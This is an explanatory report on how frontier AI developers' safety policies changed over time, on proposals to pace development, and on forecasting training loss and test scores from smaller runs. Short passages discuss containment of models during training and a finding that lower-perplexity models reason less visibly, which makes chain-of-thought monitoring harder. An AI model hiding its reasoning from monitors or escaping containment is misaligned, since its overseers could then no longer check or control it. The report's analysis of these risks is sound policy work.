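The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, had a stronger rule about stopping. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place *before* its models reached the next level.

That version also tied testing to a forecast. Anthropic was to test its models whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold, and at least every three months. The tests were meant to leave a buffer, so that if a model passed, a version with six times the effective compute would still be below the threshold. The next test was due by a fourfold increase, so it would come before a model reached the threshold.

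Anthropic could not make this work reliably. In October 2024, it reviewed its first year and found that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer. Anthropic's log of policy updates (2026) explains that the company's techniques could not produce confident predictions of this kind, so staff had used observation and rough estimates. The company thought the risk was minimal while capabilities improved smoothly, but warned that "quantitative predictions may become necessary" later. One round of tests had also finished three days late, and some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques.

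The second version, published the same month, replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect what models could do. It also extended the interval from three months to six, because frequent deadlines had left teams too little time to improve their tests. The current version, adopted less than three years after the first, has no explicit forecasting requirement, although Anthropic's models became far more capable in that time.

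Anthropic also made smaller retreats from its promises. In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level before it built models at the level below. In May 2025, eight days before it first applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard to a model, it stopped requiring that standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger at that level came from many users getting around a model's restrictions, and that theft by a few employees would hardly affect that danger. The argument is reasonable, but a promise is less useful if the company can change it just before having to keep it.

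The biggest change came in February 2026, with version 3.0. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to meet the industry standard alone. It will delay development to reach that standard if it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. If all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay to match those measures. These conditions don't cover a close race in which at least one rival lacks strong safety measures. In that case, Anthropic "would strongly consider" a pause but does not promise one.

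The rewrite also added requirements that Anthropic publish its safety goals, report on its progress towards them and explain its reasoning in the Risk Reports. It kept an older promise to have an outside party check, about once a year, whether the company followed its own procedures. Outsiders will learn more about what the company is doing, but have less of a guarantee that it will stop.

OpenAI's first framework, from late 2023, called for dangerous-capability tests at least every time effective compute doubled, according to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* preferred this to Anthropic's fourfold interval. It noted that in-context learning, the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, had emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute, so a threefold increase or less might be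 enough to change a model's risks. Version 2 of the framework ties the tests to releases instead. OpenAI said this was because better reasoning methods could improve models without large new training runs. Counting compute would therefore miss some of the improvement.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also says that the company removed persuasion from the framework and now handles it through its usage rules. The company moved nuclear and radiological risks to a research list, with no thresholds of their own. It said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

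Google DeepMind loosened its testing schedule too. In 2024, it aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress, but in 2025 it promised only regular tests. In September 2025, it extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models that can advance AI research.

### Vague thresholds, self-judgement and rivals

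Critics object that companies can interpret the thresholds to suit themselves. Words such as "meaningful" and "significantly" can be read in many ways, and Anthropic's threshold for automated research is more detailed but still open to interpretation. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic will also treat the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

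Doubling the speed means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year because the amount of compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. At double speed, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Progress may also speed up for other reasons, such as larger budgets, so someone must also judge how much of the speedup is due to automation.

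In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not cross an earlier version of this threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It clarified the threshold in April and revised it again in July, when it conceded that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July version, the company will not treat the threshold as crossed if AI tools are greatly speeding up research but the overall pace is constant or slowing.

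The companies reply that precise rules go out of date. Anthropic found that lists of required controls for future models were too rigid, and now asks what kind of argument a developer should be able to make that a model is safe. This approach may lead to better decisions about an actual model, but it makes forecasting harder. If the company may change a threshold, nobody can predict whether a model will cross it, or be sure afterwards whose forecast was right.

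The vagueness of these promises is a bigger problem because the companies judge their own compliance. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, people who want to launch a product have a large say in whether it is too dangerous to launch. OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, although a board committee oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies largely on rivals being equally risky.

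Outside review is only partial so far. Anthropic guarantees a full external review when a report covers a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that an outside safety researcher would need. The company itself judges whether both conditions apply. Its trust can request a review in other cases, and reviewers may publish their criticisms. At least 200 employees also see the unredacted report and can object. In November 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to that of employees. They could be a stronger check, particularly if they see a model during training.

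Competition is the hardest problem for a company's promise to stop development. Anthropic argues that if careful companies pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will be unable to do safety research on leading models. OpenAI can use its clause about rivals only if it rigorously confirms that a rival has released such a system, publicly acknowledges the adjustment, judges that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and remains more protective than the rival. These conditions limit a race to the bottom, but would still let two companies weaken their protections together.

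Amodei is more hopeful about competition. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which a company with better safety practices attracts staff, and its rivals copy the practices to keep up. The spread of the frameworks is some evidence for this. But companies later weakened several promises, which suggests that competition is better at getting them to publish policies than to accept delays. Still, companies sometimes delay when no written promise requires it, as Anthropic did in November 2026 when it postponed the pretraining of its next model.

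A company would lose less by stopping if its competitors had to follow the same rules. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed common thresholds at which every leading developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that a model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, would help determine when the model had reached a threshold. The proposal did not specify the first threshold or what would count as passing.

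### Evidence before training continues

If thresholds are hard to define and forecasts are unreliable, a company can take on the burden of proof by arguing that training is safe before it starts, instead of training until a test shows danger. Other industries call such an argument a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

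On 28 September 2026, OpenAI extended the idea from deployment to training. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because new abilities emerge at each level and make a safety case harder to argue for AI than for aviation or nuclear power.

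卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, published by the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's guidelines in detail. The documents for a training run should cover how the company trains the model to behave well, contains it and monitors it. One team member writes the safety case, and another writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws and independently estimates the risk. The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

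Some of the rules apply during training. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. A newly discovered problem that might undermine the safety case, such as a security flaw, should trigger a plan to pause every affected run. After a serious incident, OpenAI would publish the findings of its investigation. The company was still implementing the guidelines when it published them.

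This approach depends less on predicting exactly when a model will cross a threshold, because the safeguards are in place before every frontier run. But a case for containment still has to assume something about the model's capabilities. Isolation that contains a model with mediocre hacking skills may not contain one with excellent skills, and reinforcement learning can produce that improvement during the run. 卜's account doesn't mention an explicit capability forecast among the required documents. Adding one would give whoever writes the dissenting report a definite claim to challenge. The guidelines also focus on reinforcement learning, leaving pretraining largely to other rules.

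Amodei's plan deals with the period just after training. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for slower improvement in capabilities so that safety work could keep up. In the sequel, he proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a general slowing of the frontier, and speed limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

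Anthropic will try out a small version of the speed limit. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though it can still use the model for other work. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*). Anthropic's voluntary wait could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

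Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more model generations separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely powerful AI. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, and six of 60 to 90 days would total 360 to 540. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

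One practical advantage of the wait over an if-then commitment is that it applies to every model that advances the frontier, so nobody has to predict or prove that the model is dangerous. Two weeks may be long enough for testers to discover that a model needs stronger security, but it is far too short for the company to build that security. Unless a bad result extends the wait, the company still has to start building it before training the model.

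## Predicting training loss from smaller runs

Before training a model, a developer can forecast its loss at the end of pretraining more confidently than anything else, by extrapolating from much smaller runs.

### What loss measures

A language model reads text one token at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To calculate the loss, testers look up the probability the model gave to each token that really did come next, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose two models give these probabilities to its last two words:

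- Model 1 gives "like" 0.50 and "chocolate" 0.25, so its loss is (0.69 + 1.39) / 2 = 1.04.
- Model 2 gives "like" 0.80 and "chocolate" 0.40, so its loss is (0.22 + 0.92) / 2 = 0.57.

Model 2 predicts the sentence better, so it has the lower loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, but real text is never that predictable. Testers measure loss on held-out text, which the model did not see in training, so that it cannot score well from memory.

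Researchers often report the loss as perplexity, which is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss. Model 1's perplexity is about 2.8, so its uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens. "Log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known formula for predicting loss comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind. They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this equation to the results:

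L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E, A, B, a and b are constants that the researchers estimate from their runs. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited data, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from its limited data. The exponents a and b determine how quickly these two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow.

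The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained a larger model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size, the formula gives:

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Now suppose a developer has ten times as much compute. Compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so an even split multiplies each by the square root of ten, or about 3.16. The new model would have 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion training tokens:

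L = 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 ≈ 1.86

Ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 0.07, or about 4%, so a forecast has to be very precise to be useful. An error of 1% would be about 0.02, more than a quarter of the improvement from the tenfold increase.

The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training data. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, used roughly as much compute as Chinchilla but had 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion training tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher, higher than for Chinchilla, because having less data raises the loss more than the extra parameters lower it. Chinchilla was in fact the better model.

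Besiroglu and colleagues revised the constants in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024). They recovered the data from the original paper's charts, found that the published constants fitted it poorly, and estimated E = 1.817, A = 482.0, B = 2085.4, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. With these values, the predicted loss is 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.92 for the model with ten times the compute.

The two sets of constants give losses only about 0.03 apart for Chinchilla, but the gap grows for larger runs. For a thousand times Chinchilla's compute, the original constants give a loss of 1.78 and the revised ones give 1.86. The original prediction is below the lowest loss that the revised formula allows for any model.

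### From small runs to a large one

A developer estimates new constants for its own model instead of using DeepMind's, because the constants depend on the data, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the training method. The steps are roughly as follows.

1. It fixes the recipe: the architecture, the mix of training data, the tokenizer and the rules for adjusting settings as models get bigger.
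2. It trains a ladder of small models, each with several times more compute than the last.
3. It measures the final loss of each one on the same held-out text.
4. It fits a formula to these losses, often leaving out the largest small run at first to check that the others predict it.
5. It puts the planned size of the full run into the formula, and repeats the fit with different subsets of the small runs to see how much the answer varies.

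The table shows an invented ladder of training runs. The developer has estimated a loss floor of 1.00, and the part of the loss above that floor shrinks by 20% with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Training compute | Loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | 2.60 | 1.60 |
| 10^19 FLOP | 2.28 | 1.28 |
| 10^20 FLOP | 2.02 | 1.02 |
| 10^21 FLOP | 1.82 | 0.82 |
| 10^25 FLOP (predicted) | 1.34 | 0.34 |

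The prediction depends heavily on the floor, which nobody can observe. If the developer had assumed a floor of 0.80, the loss above it would have shrunk by between 16% and 18% at each step, which is also fairly steady, and the predicted loss would have been 1.28. Slight noise in the measurements could hide the difference between these two fits, and the developer would learn which was right only from the full run.

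The small runs also have to be well tuned. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted curves to many small models and concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make its model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They attributed much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Kaplan's team had used the same learning-rate schedule for runs of every length, so its shorter runs did worse than they could have. The resulting curves were smooth, but they led developers to build models too large for their data.

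### The GPT-4 forecast

The most famous public test of this method is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained small models with the same methods as GPT-4 and measured their loss on code from its internal codebase, which was not in the training data. It then fitted a formula with a floor and a single term for compute, much like the one in the invented ladder.

The small runs used no more than about one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the main run began, without partial results from it, and described the prediction as highly accurate. In the report's chart, the actual final loss lies almost exactly on the predicted curve.

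The result was impressive because OpenAI had to extrapolate by a factor of 10,000. The forecast relied only on the small runs, so it could probably have been ready before training. But OpenAI published it after learning the actual loss, and gave no figure for the error. Companies have little reason to publish failed forecasts, so one success doesn't show how often the method works. In the same report, OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on some coding problems, which are harder to predict than loss.

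OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that researchers put a lot of effort into making testable predictions, but that large training runs are still experiments that sometimes have surprising results.

### OpenAI's series of 13 models

OpenAI published very little about the loss of its later models until 22 November 2026, when Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gave the log-perplexity of its base models (models after pretraining but before post-training) going back to GPT-3.5. The company had hesitated to release these figures because they give competitors a clearer picture of its position.

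The series covers 13 models, all measured on a fixed set of held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase. Its losses are much lower than the Chinchilla losses, but the gap doesn't measure how much better the models are, because the two sets of losses come from different texts and tokenizers, and code is more repetitive than ordinary writing.

The table shows the main levels, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), with the equivalent perplexity added.

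| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI connects with this level |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | A model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| About 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Expected "further transformative capabilities", of an unknown kind |

Progress between these levels was very uneven. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although they came out almost three years apart. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-6.2's loss was much lower than GPT-5.2's.

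In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain of METR fitted two straight lines to the series, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and at a rate of about 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times as fast. The ratio is uncertain because there are so few models. It ranges from about four to ten depending on how METR fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

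Part of the pattern could come from how OpenAI measured it. The company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase suggests the chart might not correct for this. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens, which are each harder to predict. Without a correction, the improvement up to 2025 would look smaller than it was, making the later drop seem more sudden. But the tokenizer changed well before 2026, so this can't explain the drop itself.

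The philosopher Toby Ord raised the separate concern that newer models train on more code and may therefore have improved more on code than on other text. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), offers some evidence against this. He measured the losses of models with public weights on three mixes of data (web text, code and miscellaneous) and found that the results were closely correlated. However, each mix combined three datasets, and results on single datasets did not always agree so well. OpenAI's series relies on one dataset, which the company admits is small.

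### Compute and the calendar

The claim that loss is predictable can mean that a formula fitted to small runs will predict a large run's loss from its compute, if the recipe stays the same. It can also mean that loss falls by about the same amount each year. GPT-4's forecast tested the first claim. OpenAI's new series tests only the second, because it plots loss against release dates and the models differ in both compute and recipe. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute in place of dates. Testing the first claim properly would also require the loss that OpenAI predicted for each model before training it.

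Extrapolating the loss by date gave a poor forecast. In February 2026, extending the 2022–2025 trend line would have predicted a fall of less than 0.02 over the next nine months. The loss fell by about 0.12, according to METR's fit.

Anyone who now extends the faster line could make the opposite mistake. At 0.156 a year, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months, while at the earlier rate it would take almost three years. A security team would plan differently in the two cases, so it needs to know why the rate changed.

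The LessWrong user gw offers one explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). In gw's view, OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. In early 2026 it fixed the problems, applied two years of research at once and then used the extra computing power it had built up. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw doesn't claim to have proved this explanation, but thinks it should be the default until someone offers a better one.

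If gw is right, the loss fell quickly because OpenAI changed the inputs quickly, and the relationship between loss and compute could still be steady. People at OpenAI who knew the new recipe and the planned compute could have predicted the drop, but outsiders could not have predicted it from only a chart of past releases. The decline might also slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog of improvements.

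Data from Anthropic fits this reading fairly well. Its chief science officer, Kaplan, published the company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a reply to OpenAI. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. The change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat, as Techkoll reports from METR's updated analysis. The companies used different datasets, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared.

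The fast rate could also continue. Pachocki thinks a similar burst of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that he expects AI to contribute to them. In that case the recipe would keep changing, and developers would have to repeat their small runs often to keep the forecasts useful.

### A shared limit based on perplexity

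Pachocki published the series to support his proposal for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone, and would then agree on the next limit. Pachocki believes that surprising new abilities arise mainly from better compression, which is mathematically equivalent to better prediction, and that perplexity could therefore give developers a common measure of general intelligence.

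He also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range, and how to check their safety cases for flaws, by the time anyone first uses one. He does not know what those models will be able to do, and warns that today's tests may not cover it.

Developers can estimate loss fairly well from small runs, unlike capabilities, so they would usually know before training whether a model would cross a limit on loss. A loss limit also takes account of better algorithms, which a compute threshold does not. Tenobrus, a METR employee speaking personally, made this second point in a comment quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, saying that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently, which a limit on compute alone would miss.

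Loss is also directly linked to safety. Developers currently rely on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, to spot bad behaviour. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower base-model perplexity are better at reasoning without writing anything out. The company expects this and other changes to make its models harder to monitor as they become more intelligent, which is why Pachocki suggests a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring as one possible milestone.

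He acknowledges four problems with the proposal, which *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists: losses are hard to compare across companies, a loss does not correspond to any test that people can act on, the measure misses progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low the loss can go. This unknown floor also makes long extrapolations uncertain.

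The second problem is especially important for forecasting. OpenAI can say that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce major mathematical results because it has already seen this happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A developer that forecasts a loss of 0.69 has reason to expect an unusually capable model, but it can't tell from that number alone whether to prepare for a model that is better at hacking, biology or something else.

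### Comparing companies fairly

Loss per token depends on the tokenizer, so a single numerical limit would treat companies differently. Suppose two models read the same 1,000 characters of text. The first model splits the text into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, for a total of 200. The second splits it into 320 tokens with an average loss of 0.70, for a total of 224. The second model has the lower loss per token even though it is worse at predicting the text.

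*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so an uncorrected limit would make Anthropic's models look closer to the bar. OpenAI employees quickly replied that the proposal was not yet that specific and that the correction is easy. The arithmetic is indeed easy. Testers can divide the total by the number of characters, which gives 0.200 for the first model above and 0.224 for the second.

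Choosing the text on which to measure loss is harder. O'Shei (2026) objects in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that loss varies with the dataset and is an imperfect indicator of real-world risk. OpenAI cannot easily share its private codebase with its rivals, and any public text may end up in somebody's training data. Larsen and colleagues think a competent third party could build a shared test set fairly easily. The third party would have to keep the texts secret and replace them regularly.

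A company could also make its loss look worse on purpose. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick, but there are probably subtler ones. A company might switch from next-token prediction to another training method for good technical reasons, and auditors would have to decide whether that counted as cheating.

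### Progress that loss does not measure

The most serious objection is that loss only measures pretraining. According to Lorica, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Techkoll cites a similar finding at Anthropic, where large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved the models but hardly changed their loss.

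Conversely, OpenAI's loss fell sharply in 2026 without a matching jump in two broad measures of ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index. On 5 December, three METR researchers suggested a possible reason: models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens to work through a problem, and OpenAI's models have improved at this and at basic prediction at different times. If so, better reasoning could have driven the gains in ability while the loss was flat, and better pretraining could have contributed more in 2026. Their note is an early hypothesis, and METR reviewed it less thoroughly than its full reports.

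Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a limit. He studied 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. After correcting the losses for differences between tokenizers, he fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from its release date and its base model's loss. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

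On that estimate, a perplexity limit would slow progress by about half. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies, whose models are not public. The result might also change once a limit took effect, because companies would move staff and computing power from pretraining to post-training. Lorica reports that Anthropic raised this concern in its response, since reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems. Larsen and colleagues think post-training alone could plausibly turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher.

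A loss forecast is therefore more useful as a warning than as reassurance. If the forecast loss is far below that of any earlier model, the developer has good reason to start working on security before training. If the forecast shows no improvement, the finished model may still be much more capable than the last one, as o3 was.

A limit could also create risks later, because researchers could keep finding better pretraining methods while it was in force without using them in a full-size run. If the companies then relaxed the limit, or one of them broke it, capabilities could rise very quickly, and a thief who stole the methods could use them immediately. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal because a temporary delay would give safety researchers more time. They would support it much more strongly if it also restricted the build-up of unused methods. They also note that Pachocki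 does not say who would decide whether a company had crossed the limit.

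## Predicting test scores from smaller runs

A security team needs to know what a model will be able to do, not just its loss. The closest thing researchers can forecast from small runs is a downstream score, which is the model's result on a test of a practical task, such as answering science questions or writing short programs. These forecasts are much less reliable than loss forecasts, and researchers disagree about how much to trust them.

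### Two ways to forecast a score

In the two-step method, the developer first forecasts the full run's loss, then uses a second curve to convert that loss into a score. It fits the second curve to models whose loss and score it already knows. This curve is usually S-shaped, with scores no better than guessing when the loss is high, climbing steeply as the loss falls, and levelling off near the maximum.

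Take the invented ladder of training runs from the previous section, which gave a predicted loss of 1.34. Suppose earlier models of the same design suggest that scores on a four-choice test follow this formula:

Score = 25% + 75% / (1 + e^(10 × (L − 1.4)))

L is the loss, and 25% is the score from guessing. A loss of 1.34 gives a score of 73%. If the developer had assumed the lower floor, it would have predicted a loss of 1.28 and a score of 83%. A small error in the predicted loss can therefore cause a large error in the predicted score.

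The direct method leaves out the loss and predicts the score from compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a study from Apple, use this formula:

−ln(Q) = A / C^a

Q is the share of questions the model gets right, C is training compute, and A and a are constants that the researchers estimate separately for each test. Suppose a model trained with 10^20 FLOP scores 20% and one trained with 10^21 FLOP scores 40%. The left side is 1.61 for the first model and 0.92 for the second, so it shrinks by 43% with each tenfold increase in compute. At 10^22 FLOP it would be 0.52, giving a score of 59%, and at 10^23 FLOP the score would be 74%.

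On multiple-choice tests, the researchers first remove the credit for guessing. A score of 40% on a four-choice test counts as (40 − 25) / 75, or 20%. The basic formula assumes that a model with unlimited compute would get every question right, which is impossible if the answer key is wrong or ambiguous for some questions.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Both methods need the small runs to show a trend, but on some tests they show none. In the two-step example, the largest of the small runs has a loss of 1.82 and would score 26%, and the next largest would score 25%. A developer with only these runs would conclude that its models were guessing, and it could not tell where the steep part of the curve begins.

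*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) lists dozens of such cases. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a test of simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump only at about 10^23 FLOP, so a forecast based on the GPT-3 results would have been wrong for LaMDA.

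Flat results can also mislead the people who built the model. In a test called Word in Context, the model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. Google later trained PaLM, which had the same basic design, with about eight times as much compute, and PaLM did better than chance.

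Wei and colleagues also found that the usefulness of elicitation techniques can jump with scale. Prompting a model to write out its reasoning step by step helped with mathematical word problems only in models trained with more than about 10^23 FLOP. A developer that tried the technique on small models might have dismissed it and then underestimated what a larger model could do with it.

### How marking can produce a jump

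*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the sudden jumps in test scores come from how researchers mark the answers. A model may improve steadily but get no credit until its whole answer is right.

Suppose a correct answer has ten tokens, and a model gets each one right with probability p. If the errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is p^10.

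| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

The average number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the share of fully correct answers stays near zero for a long time and then jumps. A short test makes the jump look sharper. On a 100-question test, a model with a 0.1% chance of answering each question correctly would score zero about nine times in ten. The calculation assumes that a model's errors are independent, which they are not, but it reproduces the shape of the published jumps well.

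Schaeffer and colleagues then tested this explanation on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. Their ability seemed to appear suddenly when the researchers accepted only exact answers, but it improved smoothly when they counted the wrong tokens in the same answers. They also added more test questions and found that even the smallest model did better than chance.

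The same pattern appeared in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the claimed jumps occurred under two ways of marking: exact matches, and multiple-choice marking that gives credit only if the model ranks the correct option first. The researchers also produced a jump on purpose by taking image classifiers that improved gradually and giving them credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly.

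This is strong evidence that marking causes many of the jumps, but the researchers say that some emergent abilities may be real. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence. Wei and colleagues had also considered marking as an explanation but thought it incomplete, partly because it did not account for why the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning suddenly become better than chance.

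### Which score matters

Forecasters can use a hidden steady improvement only if they know beforehand which score matters and how to calculate it from the steady measure. In safety, the score that matters is often all-or-nothing. An attacker who completes nine of the ten steps needed to break into a network has usually not broken in. Giving partial credit for those steps would smooth the graph, but the danger would not arrive any more gradually.

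The forecaster could instead extrapolate the smooth measure and then convert it back into the chance of complete success. But the conversion depends on the task. For a 100-token answer, 90% accuracy on each token gives a success rate of about 0.003%, 99% gives 37%, and 99.9% gives 90%. A model that improves from 90% to 99% accuracy would go from about 35% to 90% success on the ten-token task, but only from near zero to 37% on the 100-token one. A forecaster who has not yet decided which tasks are dangerous, or how long they are, cannot make this calculation.

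Finding a smooth measure is also much easier after a jump than before it. BIG-Bench has about 40 measures, so someone looking back has a good chance of finding one that was rising all along. Wei and colleagues had found such a measure in 2022 on six BIG-Bench tasks. The loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores were still close to chance. Researchers could tell from this that the models were making progress, but not how large a model would need to be before its score rose.

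### Wrong answers on multiple-choice tests

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast, even though the model only has to pick from a short list. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*

Testers calculate a multiple-choice score in stages. They start with the probability the model gives the correct answer, out of everything it could write next. Then they compare this with the probabilities of the other options. Finally, they mark the question right if the correct option has the highest probability. The first number depends only on the correct answer, but the later stages also depend on the probabilities of the wrong options.

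Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. If it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly over three wrong options, each gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly, but if it gives the whole 0.6 to one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. Even a perfect forecast of the 0.4 is therefore not enough to predict whether the model will answer correctly.

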